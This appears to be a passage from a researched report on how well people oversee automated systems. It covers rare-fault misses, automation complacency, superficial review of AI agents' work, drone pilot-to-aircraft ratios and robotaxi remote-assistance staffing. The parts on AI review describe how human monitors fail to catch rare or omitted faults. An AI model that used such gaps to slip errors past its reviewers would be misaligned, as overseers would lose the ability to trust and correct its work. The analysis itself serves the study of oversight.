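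*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. The program followed a quarter of the searches with a question about whether they had been thinking about the task. People who were shown fewer targets reported more mind wandering, and people whose minds were wandering missed more targets. In most of the analyses, the rarity of the target explained little more once mind wandering was accounted for.

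Dewis and colleagues do not rule out that rarity has an effect of its own, and there are good reasons for caution. Rarity made people answer "absent" faster, which daydreaming cannot explain because it made them slower. The experiment also relied on people's own reports of daydreaming. The researchers withheld feedback so that people would not blame daydreaming for their mistakes, but Fleck and Mitroff's participants often noticed their mistakes without any feedback.

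### Do professionals make the same mistakes?

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which rarity had no significant effect on how accurately image readers detected disease.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the regular workload of a hospital breast-screening service with 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, knowing it was an experiment.

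The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but that difference could be due to chance.

This is the best evidence that the effect carries over to experts, but the setting changed along with the rarity, so clinic interruptions or time pressure could explain some of the gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also note that Gur's team reanalysed its data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence had shifted with rarity. Laboratory studies that report only overall accuracy can miss such a shift.

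Some kinds of fault can also be much rarer than others. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game where some items hardly ever appeared. Players caught 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI agent can go wrong in hundreds of ways, so a reviewer who regularly catches the common mistakes may still miss one they have never seen.

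### Automation complacency

The effects described so far would occur even without a machine to trust. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines a person as complacent when they monitor an automated system, check it less often than they should, and miss or mishandle a failure as a result. It describes an experiment that varied the machine's reliability. People caught more of the machine's failures when it failed more often, but even with a low-reliability machine, they detected errors less well than people who did the work by hand.

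The usual explanation is that people with several tasks pay less attention to whatever seems to be working without them, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued in the standard review. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, which draws on their review, notes that complacency tends to increase with workload, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because that takes less effort than working it out. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over.

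Complacency is different from boredom, and a company can cause either one. Supervisors with too little to do may get bored and daydream, while busy supervisors tend to grow complacent about machines that have been reliable and neglect them.

The definition of complacency is contentious because it depends on how often someone "should" check. A supervisor who looks once an hour at a machine that fails once a year may be dividing their attention sensibly and still miss the failure. In that case the assignment is at fault, and calling the supervisor complacent shifts the blame away from whoever set the staffing level.

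The relationship between complacency and mind wandering is also unclear. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* suggests they are linked, because operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours underestimate the chance of failure and trust the system too much. But an experiment in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. If that finding is correct, warning people about a machine's faults might make them trust it less without stopping their minds from wandering.

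### Why better machines hide their remaining faults

As a machine becomes more reliable, its faults become rarer, so people catch a smaller share of them (the low-prevalence effect). They also have more reason to trust the machine. The remaining faults are probably subtle, since engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first. People also lose practice. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skills they need for it.

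Greater reliability can still mean that far fewer faults get through, even though people catch a smaller share of them. At the miss rates in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if half the images contained one (7% of 500), but only three if 1% did (30% of 10).

A company that assumes the old catch rate still holds will underestimate how many faults people miss. Applying the 7% miss rate to the rarer targets would give a forecast of 0.7 misses per 1,000 images, less than a quarter of the real number. If the company relied on that forecast to increase its volume twelvefold, it would be back to about 36 misses for every 1,000 images it used to process. It therefore has to measure the catch rate again whenever the machine improves.

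### What helps, and by how much

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection. Telling people how they were doing also worked, but urging them to pay attention did not. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline and took up about a tenth of the working time. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour off would take much more staff time. Each post would need two people on duty, or eight to ten on the payroll for round-the-clock cover, unless they did other useful work in between.

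Fleck and Mitroff's undo key cut misses of rare targets from 31% to 10%. Many other remedies have failed, and Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at and splitting the display in two. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but it came back once they had to decide whether that item was a target, which is the same decision an approval button requires.

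*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding some targets more than others helped people find the rare ones, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. Short bursts of searching in which targets are common and people get feedback also help, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts increased false alarms too. Planted test items can help as well.

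Experiments on double reading have had mixed results on whether a second reviewer reduces the effect. The result may depend on how a company combines the two opinions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label images for training AI systems. In one of its studies, when only 10% of images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling several people's judgments raised the miss rate.

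If three reviewers each miss 60% of faults independently, a majority vote misses 65%. If any one of them can stop the action, the three together miss only 22%, though real reviewers will miss more than that if they tend to miss the same faults. Letting any one reviewer stop the action also causes more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions, together they stop 14%.

### Checking the work of AI

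Few of these experiments involved modern AI, whose output is harder to check than a clock hand. The fault may be something the output leaves out. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* raises a related worry that an AI system told to look for one thing may omit another hazard it would otherwise have reported, and a reviewer who reads only the report would see no sign of the omission.

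*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed people about how they check the work of AI agents. They checked more when the stakes seemed high and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. Some of this was deliberate, sensible delegation. But people also described staying busy with an agent while looking only at surface signs, such as whether it had finished or whether the application ran. One participant said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several recognised the problem only when an output wasn't what they expected.

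These interviews cannot show how many errors people missed, but they suggest that asking reviewers whether they are paying attention will not reveal much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes watching reviewers' behaviour instead, for example whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

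## How many aircraft does one drone pilot control in practice?

A US Air Force pilot on duty with large drones has usually controlled one aircraft at a time, and the Air Force has employed between six and ten pilots to keep that one aircraft in the air. Some companies that deliver goods by small drone have permission to let one pilot control several aircraft at once.

### Why an unmanned aircraft needs so many people

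Most of the military record concerns the Predator, an armed surveillance drone that the Air Force retired in 2018, and its larger successor, the Reaper. Each has a crew of two: an officer who flies the aircraft and an enlisted sensor operator who works the cameras. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), a planning document, also counts an intelligence coordinator as part of the mission crew. Most crews work from bases in the United States, while a small team overseas handles take-off and landing.

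The Air Force measures drone operations in combat air patrols. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2014), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines a patrol as keeping one aircraft in flight nearly around the clock, including travel time to and from the target area. Each patrol requires about four aircraft, three overseas and one at home for training.

The crew ratio is the number of crews per patrol. The Air Force's target was 10 to 1, or ten pilots and ten sensor operators for each aircraft in the air. That figure counts all the crews employed, but only one pilot was on duty per aircraft at any time.

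Ten pilots per post is about twice the usual four or five people, because pilots also train, attend briefings and do administrative work. The Office of the Secretary of Defense worried that ten was too many, and a 2008 Air Force study recommended nine, but the Air Force kept ten. Headquarters officials later told GAO that even ten was probably too few. The 2008 study had left out some of the squadrons' work, including launching and recovering aircraft and evaluating flight safety.

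The Air Force calculated that it needed at least 1,600 pilots for 65 patrols, or about 25 per patrol, including those in staff jobs and training. *RPA Vector* projected that more than 9,900 people would support drone operations by 2017, including the analysts who study the video. Across 65 patrols, that would be about 150 people for each aircraft in the air.

One reason for these numbers is that a drone can stay up longer than its crew can work. Lt. Col. Rob Perrin, a reservist who returned to active duty to fly Predators, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a drone "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie". An ordinary aircraft has to land when its crew's duty day ends, but a fresh crew can take over a drone in flight.

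### What happened when pilots ran short

The Air Force flew 12 patrols in fiscal year 2006, 33 by 2008, and 60 by 2015, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). The Air Force tried to refuse some requests from field commanders because meeting them would push the crew ratio too low. The Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, overrode some of these refusals.

In its 2014 report, GAO found that the actual ratio had moved between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol, and officials said it had sometimes dropped to 6. If one pilot is at the controls for all 168 hours of the week, the flying time works out like this:

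| Pilots employed per patrol | Status | Flying hours per pilot per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Target | 16.8 |
| 8.5 | Top of the actual range | 19.8 |
| 7 | Bottom of the actual range | 24 |
| 6 | Occasional low point | 28 |

The 28 hours exclude everything else that pilots do. In Air Force surveys, over 57% of the drone personnel who responded said they worked more than 50 hours a week. Pilots in seven of GAO's ten focus groups said constantly rotating shifts disturbed their sleep. The Air Force researchers who ran the surveys thought higher crew ratios would reduce stress more than anything else. Headquarters officials in charge of personnel and operations had not heard of this research until GAO began its review.

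Training also suffered. One unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions in a year but only 940 hours of training. In 2015, GAO sampled training records from seven units and found that only 35% of pilots had completed the training for all their missions, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force had also pulled instructors out of its training unit to fly missions, which kept patrols going but reduced the supply of new pilots.

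An Air Force instruction warns that flight safety suffers when the crew ratio is too low. Tired pilots with gaps in their training make that plausible, but this evidence is indirect because it shows long hours rather than errors. The focus groups were also small, and participants often disagreed. Pilots in eight of the ten groups said the work was rewarding.

In November 2015, the Air Force made ten the minimum ratio, according to GAO's *Air Force*, which follows up on the 2014 recommendations. Between August 2015 and September 2019, the number of active-duty pilots rose by 45%, from 908 to 1,320. But authorised posts rose almost as fast, from 1,168 to 1,652, so the shortfall only shrank from 22% to 20%. Part of that shortfall reflects a higher staffing standard, because the Air Force was also expanding so that units could take regular breaks from combat to rest and train.

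The shortage of sensor operators was worse, at 28% in September 2019. Private contractors were offering experienced operators more than $100,000 a year. After the Air Force introduced extra pay and bonuses, the share of first-term operators who re-enlisted rose from 42% in fiscal year 2017 to 64% in the first part of 2019.

Instructors remained scarce. The main training unit had filled 110 of its 147 posts for pilot instructors, and the Air Force had based that number of posts on a 49-day course, which by then took 83 days. A company that understaffs its control room could also run short of trainers if they are the same people as its most experienced supervisors.

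### One pilot with four Predators

Giving each pilot more aircraft would have eased the pilot shortage, and the Air Force tried this early. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes tests over southern Nevada in September 2005 in which each pilot controlled four Predators at once. The Air Force first used this multi-aircraft control system on a mission in the Iraq war in March 2006.

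*Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes a system with which one pilot could actively engage a target with one Predator while three others flew near stationary targets. Each of the four aircraft kept its own sensor operator. Pilots learned on real missions, starting with one or two aircraft. By July 2006 they had reached three, and the squadron planned to reach four by January 2007. The system also needed fewer ground control stations, which were in short supply.

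But controlling several aircraft at once did not become the normal way to fly. In May 2009, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said that the service flew one Predator with one crew from one station. He called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple "Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants"* (2009). Janes also reports that no one adopted a multi-aircraft system developed by General Atomics, which makes these drones.

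The 2006 system saved less labour than "one pilot, four aircraft" suggests, which probably limited its appeal. Four ordinary crews contain eight people, while the 2006 system used one pilot and four sensor operators. It therefore cut the number of pilots by 75% but the total crew by only 38%.

It also worked only while at most one aircraft needed the pilot's full attention. If each of the four needs it 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time. At 25% each, that rises to 26%. Aircraft supporting the same battle are likely to get busy together, which makes overlaps more frequent.

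Researchers disagreed about whether one person should control several drones. Porat and colleagues recount an exchange in which Hancock and colleagues called multi-drone control an example of "what design can do, not what design should do". John Senders replied that it was useful and practical with suitable displays. He added that the ratio of aircraft to operators becomes irrelevant if one treats the whole team as a single flexible system. The Air Force's experience partly supports his second point, since the number of pilots was a poor guide to how many people a patrol needed.

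An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities* suggested that a sensor operator could handle simple jobs such as watching a site, and a pilot could take over if the mission called for an air strike.

General Atomics later built a controller on a similar principle, described in GA-ASI's *Multi-Mission Controller (MMC)*. One person manages several aircraft in transit or on routine surveillance. If one of them gets a strike mission or another fast-changing task, that person hands that aircraft to a dedicated crew. The company demonstrated the controller with Reapers in 2019. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024) reported that a single crew used a different, government-owned system to control three Reapers at once in a December 2023 demonstration for the Air Force's special operations command.

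Handing busy aircraft to other crews makes a high ratio more realistic, but the unit must keep those crews in reserve. Three operators could look after twelve quiet aircraft. If three of those aircraft then got strike missions, the unit would immediately need three more full crews. Counting the reserve crews in the ratio would make it more accurate.

Handovers also carry risk. In 2009, a Predator crashed into a mountainside in Afghanistan while a pilot in the war zone and a pilot in the United States were transferring control. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, investigators blamed "channelized attention", meaning that the operators had focused too narrowly and lost track of the wider situation. A high ratio didn't cause the crash, since more than one pilot was attending to the aircraft, but any system that relies on handing over aircraft when trouble starts will create more of these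 transfers.

### Permission to fly several delivery drones

Ordinary US rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one at a time, and the pilot must be able to see it. A company needs permission from the FAA for its pilots to fly several at once or out of sight.

Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and other goods, has such permission. One FAA *Certificate of Waiver* lets its delivery pilots operate more than one drone at once and fly over people. A second allows flights of multiple drones beyond the pilot's sight. The waivers lift the usual limit but don't specify a staffing ratio, because "more than one" aircraft could mean two per pilot or twenty.

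Another of Zipline's approvals came with 95 conditions, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. Zipline has to keep its Sparrow drone below 400 feet and submit a collision-avoidance plan for every location. Its pilots must steer drones well clear of other drones and of aircraft with people aboard. During an uneventful flight, then, the pilot mostly has to supervise the drone and the airspace around it.

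Some of that work involves coordinating with other companies. The Robot Report describes operators calling or texting each other about upcoming flights nearby, which gets harder as flights multiply. The FAA has since authorised Zipline and Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to keep their drones apart through a traffic management system that the industry runs under FAA oversight. This should affect staffing, because pilots who no longer have to arrange separation by phone have more time for each drone.

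Companies can also widen the pool of possible pilots. In April 2021, the FAA allowed UPS Flight Forward, the drone delivery arm of UPS, to use remote pilots who lacked commercial pilot certificates. AIN (2021), an aviation news outlet, noted that the industry expected rapid growth to make trained staff hard to recruit. The Air Force had the same problem, but it had less room to relax its requirements because its pilots would fly armed aircraft in combat.

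### Part 108

The FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Badgi (2026) argued in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could allow routine use of drones for deliveries, emergency response and infrastructure inspection.

The FAA missed its 7 December 2026 deadline for the final Part 108 rule. It had published its proposal in August 2025, almost 11 months late, and Congress had given it 16 months from then to finish. When the deadline passed, the final text was still under White House review, where it had been since July, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

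AUVSI, the drone industry's association, urged the government to publish the rule because operators had planned around the timetable. It also wanted a clear path for companies that already hold waivers and requirements that match the risk of each operation.

The main objections came from AOPA, which represents owners and pilots of private aircraft. Ryan's earlier article, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), explains that under the proposal, aircraft with people aboard would sometimes have to give way to drones if the aircraft were not electronically broadcasting their position. They would keep the right of way when arriving at or leaving airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA wanted to keep the existing right-of-way rules, which depend on how manoeuvrable an aircraft is, and wanted drones to be able to detect and avoid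 every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position.

Neither article mentions a limit on the number of drones per person, but right-of-way rules affect how many one person can supervise. An overseer has fewer conflicts to resolve if other aircraft have to keep clear of drones. If drones must avoid everything, either their own sensors or a person has to keep them clear, and a person could not do that for many drones. AOPA's position would therefore make high ratios depend on better technology. That seems reasonable when the alternative is to expect the pilot of a small aircraft to spot a drone and get out of its way.

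### Why a delivery pilot may manage more than a Predator pilot

The four-Predator system did work when three of the aircraft had little to do. Delivery drones have little to do for most of a normal flight, and operators in simulators could monitor far more drones than they could control. Delivery drones follow planned routes and drop off packages, so nobody has to identify a target or decide whether to fire. They also don't need sensor operators to study their video, as the military aircraft did, which limited the savings in that system. An inspection company would lose part of this advantage if it needed someone to examine the pictures live.

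Delivery companies also have more control over their workload, because they can delay launches when pilots are busy or the weather is bad. The Air Force could not rely on refusing missions, since the Joint Staff could overrule it, and a Predator watching over soldiers could not leave just because its pilot was overloaded.

Low altitude also helps, because fewer aircraft with people aboard fly below 400 feet. But a single helicopter could still cross the paths of several drones and require the pilot to make several urgent decisions at once. The ratio is safe only if the drones can handle most of such an encounter by themselves.

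Finally, a delivery drone's failure is usually less serious than a military drone's. The Predator that crashed in 2009 was carrying a missile, and the loss came to about $3.8 million. A delivery drone that turns back causes little more than a delay, but one that falls can still kill someone, especially if the operator is allowed to fly over people.

There is too little accident evidence to determine which ratio is safe. The 2009 crash is one case, and the pilots involved were not flying several aircraft each. A delivery company's overall safety record would not be enough either. Even if a company flew a million deliveries without a collision, statisticians could rule out only a collision rate above about three per million, at 95% confidence. And if most of those flights took place with two drones per pilot, the record would provide little evidence about the safety of twenty. Regulators would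 need to know how many drones each pilot was overseeing during every accident and near miss, and how many flights took place at each ratio.

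## How many robotaxis does one remote worker cover?

In February 2026, each remote agent on duty at Waymo covered about 43 vehicles, or perhaps 25 counting only the cars on the road. Waymo is the only American robotaxi company to publish both its fleet size and the number of agents on duty. An agent's workload depends mainly on how often the cars send requests for help, which Waymo and its American competitors do not disclose.

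### From the car's question to its decision

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close, and software routes it to a free remote agent who has passed a test for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the problem.

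The simplest answer is a fact, such as "the left lane is closed". The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software checks the answer against what its sensors detect, then decides whether to use it. In one case described in Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the car delayed following a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If a car stops and cannot continue even with advice, Waymo sends someone to move it manually.

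Waymo's cars also send questions when they could confidently proceed without an answer, but sometimes they do wait for one. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that a car at a dark traffic light may stay where it is until an agent confirms that it can go. These waits became a serious problem during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

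Most exchanges last only seconds, but emergencies take longer. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer needed Waymo's help to switch a car to manual driving so he could move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that the episode lasted under three minutes. In three minutes, an agent could have answered a dozen 15-second questions.

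### Waymo's numbers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds weekly totals to the figures of 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles: over 4 million miles and over 400,000 rides. Seventy posts filled for all 168 hours of the week come to 11,760 agent-hours, which gives three ratios:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 3,000 / 70 | About 43 |
| Miles per agent-hour | 4,000,000 / 11,760 | About 340 |
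| Rides per agent-hour | 400,000 / 11,760 | About 34 |

The first ratio includes cars that are off the road, but the mileage gives a rough idea of how many are driving. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour across the fleet. If a car in service averages 15 mph, including stops at lights and kerbs, about 1,600 cars are on the road at an average moment, or 23 per agent. At 12 mph, the figures would be about 2,000 cars and 28 per agent. Both speeds are guesses, and the evening peak will be busier than the average.

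Seventy people could not be driving 1,600 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* makes a similar argument against the suspicion that robotaxis are remote-controlled. The numbers are convincing on this point, but they don't show whether 70 agents are enough.

By October 2026, Waymo's fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars, and the company reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article gave no new figure for agents. To keep the ratio at 43 vehicles per agent, Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty for 4,000 cars and 467 for 20,000. At four to five employees per post, the larger fleet would require around 2,000 remote agents in total. If Waymo kept only 70 on duty, each would cover 286 vehicles.

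### What seven companies told the Senate

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven withheld their intervention rates. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles, calling it confidential, although its letter to Markey stated both the number of agents and the number of vehicles.

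Waymo may have meant a more detailed ratio. To plan its staffing, the company has to count the cars in service each hour and the agents qualified for each type of request, and nobody can work out those numbers from the two totals. But that is also the ratio that would show whether enough people are on duty.

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. The concern is reasonable, because a car that requests confirmation it doesn't need would look worse than one that never requests help and makes mistakes. A shared definition of a request would help, as would separate counts of the requests that an agent answered and those that changed what the car did. Markey has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and is drafting legislation,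 according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

The companies revealed more about working conditions. This table combines their letters with their later replies to Markey's staff:

| Company | Shifts and breaks | One-way delay | Location | Can remote staff drive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 9 hours; agents can log out when tired | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from an unused tool for prompting a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
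| Tesla | 7.5 hours in the seat; two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Length not given; "regular breaks" and lunch | 333 ms at worst | Several US centres | No |
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night; lunch and other breaks away from the desk | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | About 7 hours of work; 10 minutes off per 75 worked, plus lunch | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |

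Aurora's shifts are by far the longest, and some are at night. The vigilance decrement is less of a concern for staff who answer requests, but they can still give wrong answers when tired. May Mobility has the most specific rule about breaks. It also asks agents before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses them. A questionnaire like this probably catches only people willing to admit they are tired.

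The delays matter less than Markey's report suggests, at least for remote assistance. His office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for assistance. The extra tenth of a second for agents in the Philippines is small compared with the seconds they need to look at the scene. Delay would matter more at Tesla, whose remote staff can drive the cars. Tesla gave no figure for its delays, but it checks the connection before a remote worker takes control.

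Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they have local driving licences and are trained in American road rules. Markey's office regards the lack of a US licence as a safety risk. A licence test covers basic rules, but Waymo tests its agents on each type of request, which is closer to the job. The strongest evidence would be a comparison of error rates between the agents in the Philippines and the rest on the same questions. Waymo could compile those rates from its audits.

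Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, described the most useful staffing safeguard, which is to monitor in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they get too busy, Zoox can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Unlike a fixed ratio of vehicles to people, a limit based on workload adjusts when robotaxis need more help than usual. Zoox did not say how busy its staff have to be before it acts.

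### When the agent gives the wrong answer

All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". If this were always true, overloaded or careless agents would cause delays but no danger.

The school bus incident in Austin, Texas, that Markey's report cites is a counterexample. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

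Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The Waymo car had behaved correctly before it requested help. Its software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because the sensors detect the cyclist. It had much less basis for rejecting the remote agent's answer, since it had requested help because it was uncertain about the signals. The companies' assurance is therefore plausible when advice contradicts what the car can detect, but weak when the agent supplies a fact the car lacks. Waymo can correctly say that its software made the final decision, but the agent's answer appears to have determined what the car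 did.

In his report, Markey asked whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so this was not a mistake by Waymo's overseas staff. Delayed images are also an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were out both before and after the agent answered. The agent may have hurried or misread the scene, perhaps because other cars were driving past. Waymo judges agents on correctness and withdraws their certification after a mistake until they retrain, which could make them careful. It also judges them on handling time, which gives them a reason to rush.

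Remote assistance does not explain all the illegal passes of stopped school buses. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, which suggests that it considered the software at fault. The illegal passes continued after the recall, and the NTSB is also investigating one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing*. Its final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

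In the meantime, Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a stopped school bus. If an agent wrongly answers "no" to this kind of question, the car drives past children who may be crossing the road, whereas a wrong "yes" only makes it wait a little longer. The second check would add little work, because few requests involve a stopped school bus. The investigators could also publish how many requests the agent had handled in the previous hour and how long this one took. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell from the incident whether Waymo had too few people on duty.

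### Are the cars asking for help less often?

Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. If requests per mile keep falling, each agent could cover more cars without working harder.

Data from California offer a partial check. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counted 161,824 stops with remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. These are probably what the state calls stoppage events, in which a car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. The California Public Utilities Commission introduced this category in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) after driverless cars blocked traffic and emergency crews.

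A flat rate of long stops over two quarters does not refute Waymo's claim. The count leaves out brief questions, which could have become rarer, and Waymo argues that some of the stops would have ended without help. Its cars also returned to freeways during the third quarter, which changed the mix of driving. But with a flat rate and 18% more miles driven, the number of long stops must have risen by about 18%.

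Rides fell by 3% over the same period. In the third quarter, 47.9% of miles were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1%. An empty car can still get stuck, so rides per agent-hour is a poor guide to how busy agents are, and miles per agent-hour is a better one.

At 340 miles per agent-hour and 4.9 long stops per 1,000 miles, an agent would deal with roughly 1.7 long stops an hour. If each took five minutes of attention, they would occupy the agent for about eight minutes of that hour, or 14% of the time. This estimate assumes that California's rate of long stops applies everywhere and that Waymo's number of agents has grown as fast as its mileage since February.

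Long stops alone would therefore leave agents with plenty of time, but the number of short questions is unknown. If each question takes 15 seconds, agents would reach the 70% utilisation limit when the cars sent one about every 2.5 miles. On average, 70 agents look sufficient unless the cars send questions very often, but this estimate doesn't cover the busiest hour.

Outsiders cannot refine this estimate much. *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) reports that companies have persuaded California to redact most of the detail in their public reports. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. These shares show progress with obstacles relative to other problems, but they do not show that the total number of interactions fell.

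### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed more than its competitors do now, but only under pressure. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. The New York Times then reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise responded that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that each car had a remote session every four to five miles and received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

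The newspaper's figure implies about 25 times as many workers per car as Cruise's. The two are compatible because the newspaper's figure covered everyone who kept the fleet running, while Cruise's covered only remote assistants.

Cruise's figures, unlike Waymo's, also allow an estimate of utilisation, the share of time an assistant is busy. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time would keep one assistant busy 30% of the time. Twenty cars at 4% would raise that to 80%, which is already too high. If Waymo's cars needed as much help as Cruise's did, an assistant with 43 of them on the road would be busy between 86% and 172% of the time. Waymo's ratio is feasible only because its cars need less help, many of the 43 are off the road, or both.

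Cruise's session every four to five miles and Waymo's long stop every 200 miles or so are different kinds of events, so the gap between them doesn't show that the technology improved fortyfold. Cruise counted every session, including brief ones that the car started as a precaution, while the California figures count only long stops.

### Remote workers in China

In 2025, the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai told investors that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. Chinese regulators once required roughly one per three vehicles, according to Human Progress.

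Pony.ai's assistants do a broader job than Waymo's agents. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong describes staff who help cars get around road closures and check whether a car's plan to make way for an ambulance is sensible. They also remind passengers to fasten seat belts, trace lost earphones and calm people who are frightened by a normal U-turn. Waymo has a separate rider support team for passengers, so its 70 agents probably do little of this work. Thirty cars at Pony.ai could therefore be more work for one person than thirty at Waymo.

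Remote assistants are spending less time guiding cars and more time helping passengers. Assistants told Wong that a car used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, but can now usually drive around it. If a company raised the number of cars per worker in line with the fall in driving requests alone, it would overestimate how much staff time it had freed up.

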